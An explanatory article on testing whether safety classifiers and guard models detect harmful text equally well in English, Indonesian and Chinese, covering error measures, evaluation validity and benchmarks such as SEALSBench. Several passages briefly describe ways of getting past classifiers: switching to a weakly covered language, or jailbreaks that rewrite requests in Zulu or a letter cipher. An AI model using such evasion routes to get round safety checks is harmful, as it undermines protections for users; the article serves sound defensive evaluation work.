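# Cross-lingual robustness of risk classifiers in English, Indonesian and Chinese

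## What a risk classifier does and how its errors are counted

A risk classifier is a model that gives a text a score or label for how harmful it is. Online platforms run such models on posts and comments, and chatbot companies run them on users' questions and the chatbot's answers. Safety research has concentrated on English, as Kumar, Jain and colleagues observe in *PolyGuard* (2025), but these models also screen texts in many other languages. A classifier that catches nine threats in ten in English might catch seven in ten in Indonesian, or flag three times as many harmless posts in Chinese as in English. Cross-lingual robustness is the absence of such differences. Testing for it requires defining the kinds of error and then counting them separately in each language.

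### Inputs, outputs and uses

A risk classifier's input depends on its job. When moderating posts, it usually reads only the post. For a chatbot, it may read the user's prompt, the chatbot's response, or both together, since an answer like "about 200 grams" is harmless or dangerous depending on the question. PolyGuard, a classifier built by Kumar and colleagues, takes a prompt and, if there is one, a response. It outputs five results: whether the prompt is harmful, which categories of harm it falls under, the same two judgments for the response, and whether the response refused the request.

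"Harmful" here always means harmful under a particular definition. Perspective API, a commercial service, measures only toxicity, so it doesn't cover a politely worded request for help with a poison. Two classifiers that use different definitions can disagree about a text without either being wrong by its own definition.

Developers also use risk classifiers to grade safety tests. They send a chatbot a few hundred harmful requests and count the unsafe answers. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), language models do the counting. A grading error changes a published result rather than blocking someone's post. If the grader misses unsafe answers in Indonesian, the chatbot will look safer in Indonesian than it is.

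### Encoders, guard models and models given a policy

The smallest risk classifiers are fine-tuned encoders. An encoder is a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers instead of writing a reply. A final layer, trained on labelled examples, turns that list into one number between 0 and 1. *Improving Indonesian Text Classification Using Multilingual Language Model* (Putra and Purwarianti, 2020) builds Indonesian hate speech classifiers this way from two multilingual encoders, mBERT (110 million parameters) and XLM-R Large (550 million), with a cut-off of 0.5. Encoders need little enough computation to run on every post, but the training labels set their definition of harm, so changing it means relabelling the data and retraining the model.

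A guard model is a risk classifier that screens the prompts or responses of a language model. Most current guard models are themselves language models, fine-tuned to write "safe" or "unsafe", often followed by a list of categories. Kumar and colleagues made theirs from general models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, plus one of half a billion for fast use. An evaluator can also get a score from such a model, because it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text before writing a word. Dividing the probability of "unsafe" by the sum of the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" gives a score between 0 and 1. If a service returns only the word, an evaluator cannot see the score or study what would happen at a stricter or looser setting.

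A general language model can also classify text using a written policy supplied with it, rather than a fixed definition of harm. OpenAI's two gpt-oss-safeguard models reason from whatever policy the operator supplies, so the operator can change the rules by editing the policy. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. For its own internal version, OpenAI therefore runs smaller, faster classifiers first to choose which content the larger model assesses.

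That arrangement matters when testing a second language, because the large model cannot catch harmful posts that the small classifier doesn't pass on. If the small classifier passes on 80% of harmful Indonesian posts and the large model catches 95% of those, the two together catch 76%, whereas testing the large model alone would give 95%.

OpenAI tested the safeguard models in Indonesian and Chinese, but only on translated exam questions in a chat setting. At the highest reasoning effort, the larger model answered 83.6% correctly in Indonesian and 83.5% in Chinese. OpenAI points out that this test does not directly assess classification against a policy. The scores are decent evidence that the model understands both languages, but rather weak evidence about how many threats it would miss in them.

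### From one table to the usual measures

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 texts, 100 are harmful and 900 are safe. The classifier correctly flags 90 of the harmful texts and wrongly flags 45 of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall, which some papers call the defense success rate, is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 90/100 = 0.90. The false positive rate is the share of safe texts that it flags, here 45/900 = 0.05. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so doubling the number of safe texts by adding similar ones would change neither.

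Precision goes down a column instead. It is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful, 90/135 = 0.67. One flag in three is a false alarm, although the classifier goes wrong on only one safe text in twenty; there are simply many more safe texts for it to go wrong on. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.667 \times 0.90}{0.667 + 0.90} \approx 0.77$$

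The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. But F1, like precision, changes with prevalence, the share of harmful texts in the set (10% here), even if the classifier's rates of flagging harmful and harmless texts stay the same.

Accuracy, the share of all texts the classifier gets right, is 945/1,000, or 94.5%. That is only 4.5 percentage points higher than the 90% a classifier would get by never flagging anything.

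All of these figures are for one threshold, the score above which a text counts as harmful. If the operator raises the threshold so that the classifier flags 70 harmful texts and 9 safe ones, recall falls to 0.70 and the false positive rate to 0.01, while precision rises to 70/79 = 0.89. F1 is 0.78, practically the same as before, but the classifier now misses three times as many harmful texts and raises a fifth as many false alarms.

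Two other measures summarize performance across all thresholds. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, counting a tie as half. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.95 would mean the classifier ranks 85,500 of them correctly. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Random scores give an AUPRC of about the prevalence, which is 0.10 in the example. An AUPRC of 0.60 would therefore be well above chance here, but only slightly above it on a set where half the texts are harmful.

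A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often texts are actually harmful, so that about 80 of every 100 texts scoring near 0.8 are harmful. A classifier can rank texts well and still be badly calibrated. Halving all its scores keeps the texts in the same order, so AUROC and AUPRC do not change, but with the threshold at 0.5 the classifier now flags nothing. Even a smaller shift, where scores run lower in one language than in another, lowers recall in that language at a shared threshold.

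### The cross-lingual gap

Kumar and colleagues call a multilingual system robust if it performs consistently across different sources of text and different languages. Cross-lingual robustness is consistency across languages, which means the classifier should make errors about as often, and of the same kinds, when comparable content is in another language. The cross-lingual gap quantifies any failure to do this as the difference in a stated measure between two languages on comparable texts.

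A comparison between languages has to state its measure because the size and direction of the gap can depend on it. Suppose the first set of results above (90 caught, 45 false alarms) is for English and the second (70 caught, 9 false alarms) is for Indonesian. Indonesian then has an F1 0.01 higher than English but a recall 20 percentage points lower. The texts also have to be comparable. If the English set consists of blunt threats and the Indonesian set of sarcasm, the difference in results may have nothing to do with language.

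A classifier's error rates can differ between languages in missed harm, false alarms or both. More missed harm in one language leaves its speakers less protected and gives anyone who wants to get past the classifier a reason to switch to that language. False alarms cause people who have done nothing wrong to have their posts removed or their questions left unanswered. A language can also have more missed harm but fewer false alarms than another, as Indonesian does in the invented example.

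The gap between English and other languages varies widely between classifiers, even on the same texts. On RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity dataset, Kumar and colleagues measured an F1 of 85 in English and 39 in the other languages for the guard model MD Judge. For another guard model, Aegis-Defensive, the figures were 84 and 83. The F1 scores do not show how much of MD Judge's drop came from missed harm and how much from false alarms, which someone deciding whether to deploy it would need to know.

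### English, Indonesian and Chinese as input

English and Indonesian both use the Latin alphabet and put spaces between words. Chinese uses thousands of characters and no spaces, so any program that works with words must first find where each one ends. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) had to assign each language a word splitter before they could filter or even count its text in *FineWeb2*, a collection of web text in more than a thousand languages.

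Language models work with tokens instead, short pieces of text from a fixed list, and a tokenizer does the cutting. The lists suit some languages better than others. On Wikipedia text, Penedo and colleagues found that the tokenizer of Mistral-7B-V3 needs 1.45 tokens per English word and 3.03 per Chinese word. For Qwen2.5 the figures are 1.47 and 1.44. A long Chinese post can therefore overrun the length limit of one classifier and fit comfortably into another with the same nominal limit. Two older tokenizers, those of mT5 and XGLM, replace some Chinese characters with a general mark for "unknown", and whatever those characters meant is gone before classification starts. (The comparison does not include Indonesian.)

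Written Chinese also uses two character sets. Simplified characters are standard in mainland China and Singapore, and traditional characters are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The verb "to kill" is 杀 in simplified and 殺 in traditional. People who read Chinese can usually understand both, but a computer treats them as unrelated symbols, so a classifier has to learn from its training text that they mean the same thing. FineWeb2 files both sets under one script code, so readers cannot tell from its total for Chinese how much text is in each.

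In Indonesian, the comparable divide is between formal and colloquial language. Newspapers and translated test sets tend to use formal Indonesian. In messages and posts, people write *nggak*, *gak* or *ga* instead of the formal *tidak* ("not"), and shorten *yang* ("which") to *yg*. Indonesian also builds words with prefixes and suffixes, so *bunuh* ("kill") appears as *membunuh*, *dibunuh* and *pembunuhan*, and in casual writing as *ngebunuh*. A classifier whose Indonesian training data comes mostly from news sites may do well on a formal test but badly on the posts it is meant to screen.

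Code-mixing is the use of two or more languages in one text. Indonesian posts often contain English, Javanese or both, and Chinese posts contain English words and abbreviations. Such a text has no single correct place in a table of results by language, and a system that picks a classifier based on the detected language can pick the wrong one.

The three languages also differ enormously in how much text there is to learn from, though estimates of the gap vary by source. FineWeb2 holds 544 billion words of Mandarin Chinese and 60 billion of Indonesian, about nine to one. It leaves out English, which has its own collection, FineWeb. EleutherAI's *Language Data Visualization* estimates that FineWeb holds 11.5 trillion words, by dividing its 15 trillion tokens by 1.3. By that estimate, there are roughly 21 English words for each Chinese word and 190 for each Indonesian one. These ratios probably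 overstate English's lead somewhat, since FineWeb removes repeated pages only within each crawl of the web and FineWeb2 removes them across all crawls.

OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that Chinese is almost level with English in web pages across the whole web, but far behind it on the million most visited sites.

| | English | Chinese | Indonesian | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
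| Words in FineWeb or FineWeb2 | 11.5 trillion (estimate) | 544 billion | 60 billion | EleutherAI; Penedo and colleagues |
| Share of all web pages | 20.1% | 19.0% | 2.0% | OBDILCI |
| Share of pages on the million most visited sites | 21.8% | 2.8% | 1.8% | OBDILCI |

Even the share of English depends, at least in part, on choices made by the builders of a collection. For *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) gathered 16 trillion English tokens and 13 trillion in all other languages together, making English 55% of the total. By their count, English is 78% of FineWeb and FineWeb2 combined and was 35% of their own previous release. The position of Chinese depends heavily on where a developer collects text, while Indonesian comes last of the three languages on every count in the table.

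Labelled risk data is even scarcer, and the imbalance between languages is at least as large. In 2020, Putra and Purwarianti had 1.9 million English comments with toxicity labels and about 12,000 Indonesian tweets with hate speech labels, a ratio of about 160 to one. The labels also covered different things (toxicity in English, hate speech and abuse in Indonesian), and 8% of the English training texts were harmful, compared with 56% of the Indonesian ones.

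Much larger multilingual training sets now exist, but they do not necessarily include Indonesian. PolyGuardMix, which Kumar and colleagues released in 2025, has 1.91 million labelled samples in 17 languages, including English and Chinese but not Indonesian. Of these samples, 1.47 million are machine translations from an English dataset and keep the labels of the English originals. If a guard model trained on PolyGuardMix can classify Indonesian text, that ability comes from the general text its base model learned from and from risk labels in other languages.

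## What an evaluation can claim from the languages it covers

A guard model may well apply what it learned from English risk labels to Indonesian, but an evaluator needs Indonesian test texts to find out whether it does and how well. Those texts usually support a narrower claim than "it works in Indonesian."

### From the claim to the conclusion

Suppose a company wants to announce that its classifier "catches threats in Indonesian". Before anyone can test that claim, the company has to decide whose threats it means, what counts as a threat and how many the classifier must catch. Say it chooses direct messages that users in Indonesia will send through its app next year, its own policy's definition of a threat, and a recall of at least 85% at the app's threshold. An evaluator then samples recent messages, native speakers label them, and the classifier flags 270 of the 300 threats, or 90%.

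So far this is a fact about 300 messages. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish three kinds of statement that are easy to run together. "It flagged 270 of 300 threats" is descriptive. "It will flag about 90% of the threats our users send" is inferential, and holds only if the 300 resemble the rest. "Our Indonesian users are well protected" is evaluative, and it also requires recall to be a good measure of protection. (It might not be, since recall leaves out false alarms.)

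Any step from the company's sentence to its conclusion can be wrong. If the messages came from the comment section of a news site, the 90% applies to news comments. If the labellers counted insults as threats, the 90% is recall on insults and threats combined. If the evaluator used a threshold of 0.3 and the app uses 0.5, the 90% describes a setting the app doesn't use. The number looks the same in every case, so a reader can spot the fault only if the evaluator has written down the claim, the source of the texts, the labelling rules and the threshold.

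### When two error rates can be compared

Comparing the Indonesian figure with an English one can introduce further errors. Chouldechova and colleagues write about attack success rates, the share of attempts to make a chatbot misbehave that a judge counts as successful. They say two such rates can be compared if the underlying quantities are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and if each published rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Their examples compare chatbots and attack methods rather than languages, but the reasoning applies almost unchanged to missed harm in English and Indonesian.

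Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on the same chatbot, with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first attack, the researchers drew 392 responses to each harmful request, picked the most promising one and counted a success if it was harmful. For the second, they drew a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response on each try, 392 tries will produce at least one about 98% of the time, so the two percentages measure different things.

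Testing several translations of each English threat can make a classifier look worse in the other language when it performs equally well in both. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of threats in both English and Indonesian. If the evaluator writes five Indonesian versions of each threat and counts the threat as missed when the classifier misses any version, the Indonesian miss rate rises to 41%, assuming the misses are independent. The English rate stays at 10% because each threat has only one English version.

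Validity fails when the judge makes different errors on the two sides. If a share $\alpha$ of a chatbot's answers is truly harmful, the share that a judge will report on average is

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the judge's recall on harmful answers and FPR its false positive rate on safe ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give the case of two chatbots that both answer harmfully half the time. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet it reports 60% for one and 46% for the other. Those figures imply a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 on the first chatbot's answers, against 0.76 and 0.16 on the second's. Replace the two chatbots with one chatbot answering in two languages, and a risk classifier acting as judge would produce a 14-point difference in safety that does not exist. Equal accuracy in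 the two languages is no protection against this.

When an evaluation tests the classifier itself, human labels serve as the judge. In the earlier example, the classifier had a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% on 100 harmful and 900 safe texts. Suppose it performs identically in Indonesian, but the Indonesian labellers wrongly mark 20 of the safe texts as harmful. At a 5% false positive rate, the classifier would be expected to flag one of those 20, so its measured recall falls to 91/120, or 76%. Those 20 wrong labels in 1,000 create a 14-point gap in recall between the languages. Collecting more texts labelled the same way would make the recall estimate more precise without correcting this error.

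The test texts can also be milder than their category name suggests. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, each meant to break a provider's usage policy. Of the ten on political activities, they found that one clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two clearly broke no rule. A classifier should not be expected to flag those two. If the Indonesian half of a test set contains more such prompts than the English half, recall will look worse in Indonesian for a reason unrelated to the classifier.

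### When a language is missing, translated or thinly sampled

An average can make a missing language hard to notice. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reprints harmlessness scores for four chatbots in up to ten languages and adds a column for each chatbot's worst language. Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, averages 69.3 but scores 18.4 in Bengali. ChatGPT has the highest average, 85.6, but its worst-language score is 62.6, below PaLM-2's 70.1.

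In the same figures, Llama-2 has no score in Arabic or Bengali, so its average of 77.5 covers only eight languages. Vicuna's printed average is eight points lower, but it includes Arabic and Bengali, where Vicuna does badly. Over the eight languages in which both models have scores, Vicuna averages 78.9 and is slightly ahead.

An evaluation that covers a language only through translated prompts supports a narrower claim about that language. In a systematic review, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) found that many research teams build multilingual test sets by machine-translating English prompts. Such translations often shift the meaning, contain grammatical errors or describe situations that don't arise locally. A good score on an Indonesian test set built this way shows that the classifier can handle English threats translated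 into Indonesian. It may do worse on text that Indonesians write themselves, or better if the translations are badly garbled.

Some harms are missing from translated test sets. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, point to IndoSafety, a test set with seven categories specific to Indonesia. They include regional separatism and misinterpretation of Pancasila (the country's founding philosophy), neither of which appears in the widely used harm taxonomies of MLCommons and Llama Guard. Even a perfect translation of an English set built on those taxonomies would not test these categories.

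An evaluation can include a language but have so few texts in it that the result is mostly luck. A classifier that catches 18 of 20 Indonesian threats has a measured recall of 90%, but a classifier with a true recall of 75% would catch at least that many about one time in eleven. Splitting results by type of harm makes the problem worse, since 300 Indonesian texts spread evenly over 12 categories leave only 25 in each.

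These problems affect different claims differently, which is why "works in many languages" and "works in Indonesian" need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Works in many languages | A separate result for each language named, with the worst one reported |
| Works in Indonesian | Enough Indonesian texts of the kind the classifier will screen, and a stated minimum to pass |
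| Works as well in Indonesian as in English | Comparable texts in both languages, the same measure, and labels of similar quality |
| Works equally well in every language | No sample of languages can prove it, and one clear failure refutes it |

A classifier that passes in 15 of 17 languages can fairly be described as working in most of them, even if it fails badly in Indonesian. A buyer in Kenya can learn almost nothing from an excellent Indonesian result about how the classifier will perform in the languages used there.

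### What English, Indonesian and Chinese can stand for

English, Indonesian and Chinese are a fairly good set of languages for finding problems. They belong to three language families (Indo-European, Austronesian and Sino-Tibetan), and they differ in script, word boundaries and the amount of text available for training. A large performance gap among the three is enough to disprove a developer's claim that a classifier performs consistently across languages.

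Good results in English and Chinese do not show that a classifier works in Indonesian, because it can learn each language from separate training material, and Indonesian has far less of it. Results can differ even between English and Chinese. Mustafa and Wu cite a Singaporean benchmark in which Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored an F1 of 66.5% on Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and 0.06% on Chinese.

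Javanese looks like the easiest extension from Indonesian. Both are Austronesian languages, people usually write both in Latin letters today, and tens of millions of Indonesians speak both. They are still separate languages with largely different everyday vocabulary. In the IndoSafety results that Mustafa and Wu describe, chatbots that appeared safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe responses at substantially higher rates in Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. The same happened in colloquial Indonesian. So a test in formal Indonesian may not even establish the Indonesian that people use in messages, before anyone gets to Javanese. (These are results for chatbots, and a classifier reading the same texts might behave differently.)

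The larger of OpenAI's two safeguard models has almost identical exam scores in Chinese and Indonesian at high reasoning effort. At the same effort, it scores 72.7% in Swahili, about 11 points lower, and 60.2% in Yoruba. The Chinese and Indonesian scores alone would have given no reason to expect either drop.

The amount of training text in an untested language gives a reasonable first guess at how well a classifier will perform in it, but there are exceptions. In a hate speech competition covering Assamese, Bengali, Bodo and English, the best system for Bodo reached an F1 of 0.85 and the best for English 0.81, although Bodo had the least data of the four. According to Mustafa and Wu, the organisers attribute this partly to how they built the dataset, because the Bodo labels were more consistent and the texts easier. Although the result therefore doesn't show that Bodo is easy for classifiers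 in general, it does show that results from three languages with different amounts of data are a poor basis for predicting performance in a fourth.

Which languages an evaluation needs also depends on who might cause the harm. A forum whose members write in English, Indonesian and Chinese can reasonably leave out Swahili when it asks how well it moderates ordinary posts. A chatbot company that wants to stop people getting weapons advice cannot, because an attacker may pick whichever language the classifier handles worst and translate the answer afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends broader language coverage for adversarial testing for this reason. (The Forum is an industry body for frontier AI developers, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

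### How unevenly research covers languages

Yong and colleagues counted how often safety researchers study each language. They found nearly 300 papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops between 2020 and 2024. They read the papers, excluded the 28% that weren't about language model safety and recorded the languages studied in the rest. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. Researchers usually studied other languages as part of a long list, with little attention to any single one.

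English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, and Yong and colleagues describe this imbalance as growing. But their yearly counts show no clear trend in the English-only share, which was 6 of 7 papers in 2020, 8 of 11 in 2021 and 118 of 153 in 2024. Research on other languages has grown at roughly the same pace as research on English, so it remains a small part of the total.

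About half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never name the language studied, whereas every paper on other languages does. If an abstract states that "the classifier detects 92% of harmful prompts" without naming a language, readers should probably take it as a claim about English.

The search counts only papers whose abstracts contain "safe" or "safety", so it can easily miss papers on detecting hate speech or toxicity. The figures are therefore better evidence about research on chatbot safety than about research on risk classifiers.

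Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed a different set of work, 43 studies from 2021 to 2025 that deal with languages other than English. The datasets cover 111 languages. Chinese is in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, and Indonesian is not among the ten most frequent. Indonesian belongs to the Austronesian family, along with Malay, Tagalog and Javanese. Roughly a fifth of the datasets include any language from that family, so Indonesian's share can be no higher. The reviewers counted simplified and traditional Chinese as one language because some papers don't specify which they used. The count of 22 therefore doesn't show whether anyone tested both.

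Most of this research does not test classifiers directly either. In 33 of the studies, the researchers judged only a chatbot's responses, and in 23 they used a language model as a judge.

Industry has begun to acknowledge the problem. In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum says that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of more than 7,000 languages. A few dozen languages account for most of the world's speakers, so the gap is smaller for users than that ratio suggests. The choice of languages is more informative. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of harm in English, French and Chinese, with Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese planned. Malay is close to Indonesian, but a Malay result would still be only indirect evidence about Indonesian.

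The Forum accepts that nobody can test every language thoroughly and suggests tiers of testing. Languages with many speakers or known threat activity would get a full evaluation, other languages a basic one, and low-resource languages at least a minimum safety check. It also wants results reported separately by language, by dialect or script where relevant, and by type of harm, instead of as one overall score. It warns against relying on LLM judges that nobody has validated in the language being tested, citing joint tests led by Singapore in which LLM judges and human experts disagreed.

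When a chatbot product is less safe in another language, it is often unclear whether the chatbot, the classifier around it, or both performed worse, so an evaluation of the whole product cannot support a claim about its classifier. Because of this uncertainty, the Forum also recommends testing the model and the deployed product separately.

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Indian and global AI companies endorsed commitments that Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *A multilingual paradigm for AI created by all for all* calls one of them a clear but nonbinding requirement for developers to run multilingual evaluations. The wording quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* is looser. It has companies and governments working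 together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages, with the aim of making AI systems effective across languages and cultures. A company could honour that by funding a test of how well its chatbot answers farming questions in Javanese, without ever testing a risk classifier in any language. The commitment may well lead to useful test sets, but a company's endorsement of it isn't evidence that a particular product works.

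### Declared support and reported tests

Buyers mostly learn about a classifier's language coverage from the number of supported languages listed in its documentation. "Supported" can mean that the base model saw the language during its general training, that developers fine-tuned the classifier on risk labels in it, or that they tested the finished classifier on it. Only testing measures how well the classifier works in a language, and developers can test far fewer languages than they list.

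Mustafa and Wu note that DuoGuard's developers claim their open guard model supports 29 languages but evaluate it in four, all of them high-resource. Its seed training data is 81.4% English, with the rest in French, Spanish and German. The developers provide no test results for the other 25 languages. DuoGuard may still work in some of them, since its base model was trained on all 29.

Chatbot developers leave a similar gap. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading chatbots with published system reports. Twenty had wide multilingual support, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Meta's Llama 3 report gives adversarial test results for eight languages. Indonesian is not one of them, but other developers have since adapted the model for it.

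OpenAI's report on the gpt-oss-safeguard models includes classification results and some results for Indonesian, but no classification results for Indonesian. For its internal classification test, OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. It also ran two public tests, one on the moderation dataset it released in 2022 and the other on ToxicChat, a set of user queries to an open-source chatbot. The report doesn't break down any of these classification results by language.

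The Chinese and Indonesian scores come only from translated questions in MMMLU, a general-knowledge exam. They would be more useful evidence about classification if models that scored higher on the exam also classified better, but OpenAI's own figures give some reason to doubt that. The table includes gpt-oss-120b, the general model from which OpenAI made the larger safeguard model.

| | Indonesian exam questions | Chinese exam questions | Internal classification test | ToxicChat F1 |
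|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.3% | 83.6% | 32.5% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 83.6% | 83.5% | 46.3% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 80.4% | 80.0% | 43.6% | 79.9% |

*Exam scores are at high reasoning effort. Source: OpenAI.*

The general model has the best exam scores in both languages and the worst scores on both classification tests. The smallest model is about four points behind it on the Indonesian exam and 11 points ahead on the internal classification test. This comparison is between models rather than languages, and OpenAI trained the safeguard models specifically to apply policies, so some reversal is expected. Still, a model's Indonesian exam score evidently doesn't show how well it classifies. A very low exam score would be more informative, because a model that can't follow exam questions in Yoruba will probably also struggle to classify threats in Yoruba.

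Even a well-documented language list for Perspective API, the toxicity service, will soon be out of date. According to Perspective's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active until December 31, 2026, and users will get no direct help moving to a replacement. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite studies in which its toxicity scores differed significantly by language. Nobody will be able to rerun those tests after the shutdown, and platforms that used Perspective for Indonesian or Chinese will need new results for whatever replaces it.

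## Choosing and writing the test texts

To get new results for Indonesian or Chinese, a platform needs test texts in those languages. It can machine-translate an English test set, and native speakers can then edit the translations and also replace foreign details with local ones. It can also collect text originally written in the language. Many test sets mix these methods. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built RabakBench, a test set for Singapore, from local web content that they expanded with language models and translated with human checks.

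### Four ways to obtain comparable texts

Machine translation is inexpensive and keeps the content constant. If the translation is accurate and a classifier flags an English threat but misses the Indonesian version, the threat's topic and severity can't explain the difference. The evaluator can also make a paired comparison by counting the texts that the classifier catches in only one of the two languages, instead of comparing averages from unrelated texts.

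Translation often changes the meaning that a text's label was based on. If a translation program turns the threat "I'll smoke him" into a remark about cigarettes, the translation is still labelled "harmful", and a classifier that correctly lets it through is scored as having missed a harmful text.

Editing by native speakers removes most of these errors and keeps the texts paired across languages, so it is probably the best method for measuring a gap. One example is XSafety, a set of 2,800 prompts in ten languages, including English and Chinese but not Indonesian. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026), XSafety's builders machine-translated the prompts, had professionals proofread them twice and then inspected a random 10%, of which more than 99% passed.

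Good editing doesn't change what the texts are about. XSafety's builders took most of their prompts from a Chinese benchmark and, as they explain in *All Languages Matter* (2023), removed sentences associated with Chinese culture by hand. They warn that the translations may still not represent harm in other cultures. (Most of the English prompts in XSafety are therefore translations from Chinese, so an evaluator can't assume that English is the original in every parallel test set.)

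Adaptation deals with part of this problem by changing local details. A request to steal someone's social security number becomes a request to steal their NIK, the Indonesian identity number. The type of harm stays the same, and the text becomes something an Indonesian might plausibly write. But the two versions are no longer quite equivalent. If the classifier catches the English version and misses the Indonesian one, it may handle Indonesian well but fail to recognize the term "NIK". People running a platform in Jakarta would want to find that out anyway, but someone looking for the cause of a gap needs to know which details changed.

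Native text reflects the harms that occur locally and the slang, misspellings and mixed languages in which people express them. The other methods can only imitate these features. However, native texts are not paired across languages, so differences in bluntness, length or topic can also raise or lower recall.

Test prompts can be native to a language even if no user wrote them. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract rules from regional AI regulations and write test prompts in each language, with no translation at any stage. The set covers Chinese and English but not Indonesian. It is a reasonable way to check compliance in each place, but it measures a cross-lingual gap poorly because its Chinese prompts test Chinese rules and its English prompts test other rules.

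An evaluation that measures the performance gap between languages needs an edited parallel set. If it is also meant to predict how the classifier will perform on real Indonesian messages, it needs a separate set of native text.

### SEALSBench: machine translation at scale

In *SEALGuard*, Shan and Yang (2025) built SEALSBench, the largest translated test set discussed here that includes both Indonesian and Chinese. It starts from 29,604 English prompts: 18,846 safe, 8,959 unsafe and 1,799 jailbreaks (unsafe requests disguised to get past safety measures). Shan and Yang used Google Translate to translate each prompt into nine languages used in Southeast Asia, for a total of 296,040 prompts including the English originals.

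Shan and Yang measured the recall of three existing classifiers on the 90% of prompts they had set aside for testing.

| Classifier | Unsafe prompts, English | Unsafe prompts, nine other languages | Jailbreaks, all ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 58.8% | 49.6% | 41.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.7% | 29.4% | 21.9% |

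OpenAI Moderation lost half its recall outside English, and the larger Llama Guard lost about 9 points. These figures are averages over nine languages, including Lao and Khmer, which have far less training text than Chinese or Indonesian, so the drop in Indonesian alone could be much smaller.

The jailbreak column is harder to interpret because Shan and Yang compare it with plain unsafe prompts in English, so the language and the disguise change at the same time. Translation may also have damaged some of the disguises. One of the nine jailbreak methods rewrites a request in Zulu and another uses a letter-substitution cipher, and Shan and Yang describe translating the prompts after applying these methods. Using Google Translate to turn a Zulu prompt into Indonesian presumably removes most of the disguise.

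The smaller Llama Guard has 45% recall in all three languages, but this doesn't show that it is robust, because it barely detects harm in any of them. Its precision on the whole test set is 36%, and 36% of the prompts in that set are harmful. It must therefore flag safe prompts about as often as harmful ones, which is no better than guessing.

Shan and Yang then trained a guard model, SEALGuard, by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Southeast Asian language model on 5% of the data. On the test set, SEALGuard has an F1 of 98%, with recall of 97% and precision of 99%. The larger Llama Guard has an F1 of 64%, and SEALGuard's base model has an F1 of 26%.

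The design of the set makes the 98% hard to interpret. In both the training and test data, every safe prompt comes from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for training chatbots, and every ordinary unsafe prompt comes from another collection, BeaverTails. Alpaca consists largely of small chores such as rewriting a sentence. A classifier could learn that chores are safe and everything else is unsafe, score very well, and then block a worried parent who asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler. The jailbreaks come from four other datasets, but this doesn't solve the problem, because some of them are also in the training data and none of those datasets supplies a safe prompt.

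The shortcut could also hide a cross-lingual gap. A chore is still recognisable as a chore after translation into Thai, so a classifier that relied on the difference in style could score equally well in all ten languages even if it was poor at recognising harm in some of them.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that classifiers do pick up such shortcuts. He trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets with a total of 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts. One classifier reached an AUROC of 0.996 when prompts from every dataset appeared in both training and test, but only 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time for testing. A separate classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. In eleven of the datasets all the prompts have the same label, so a classifier that recognises the dataset can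 infer the label. Mixing the labels within a dataset doesn't fully solve the problem. In five mixed datasets, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was new to the classifier.

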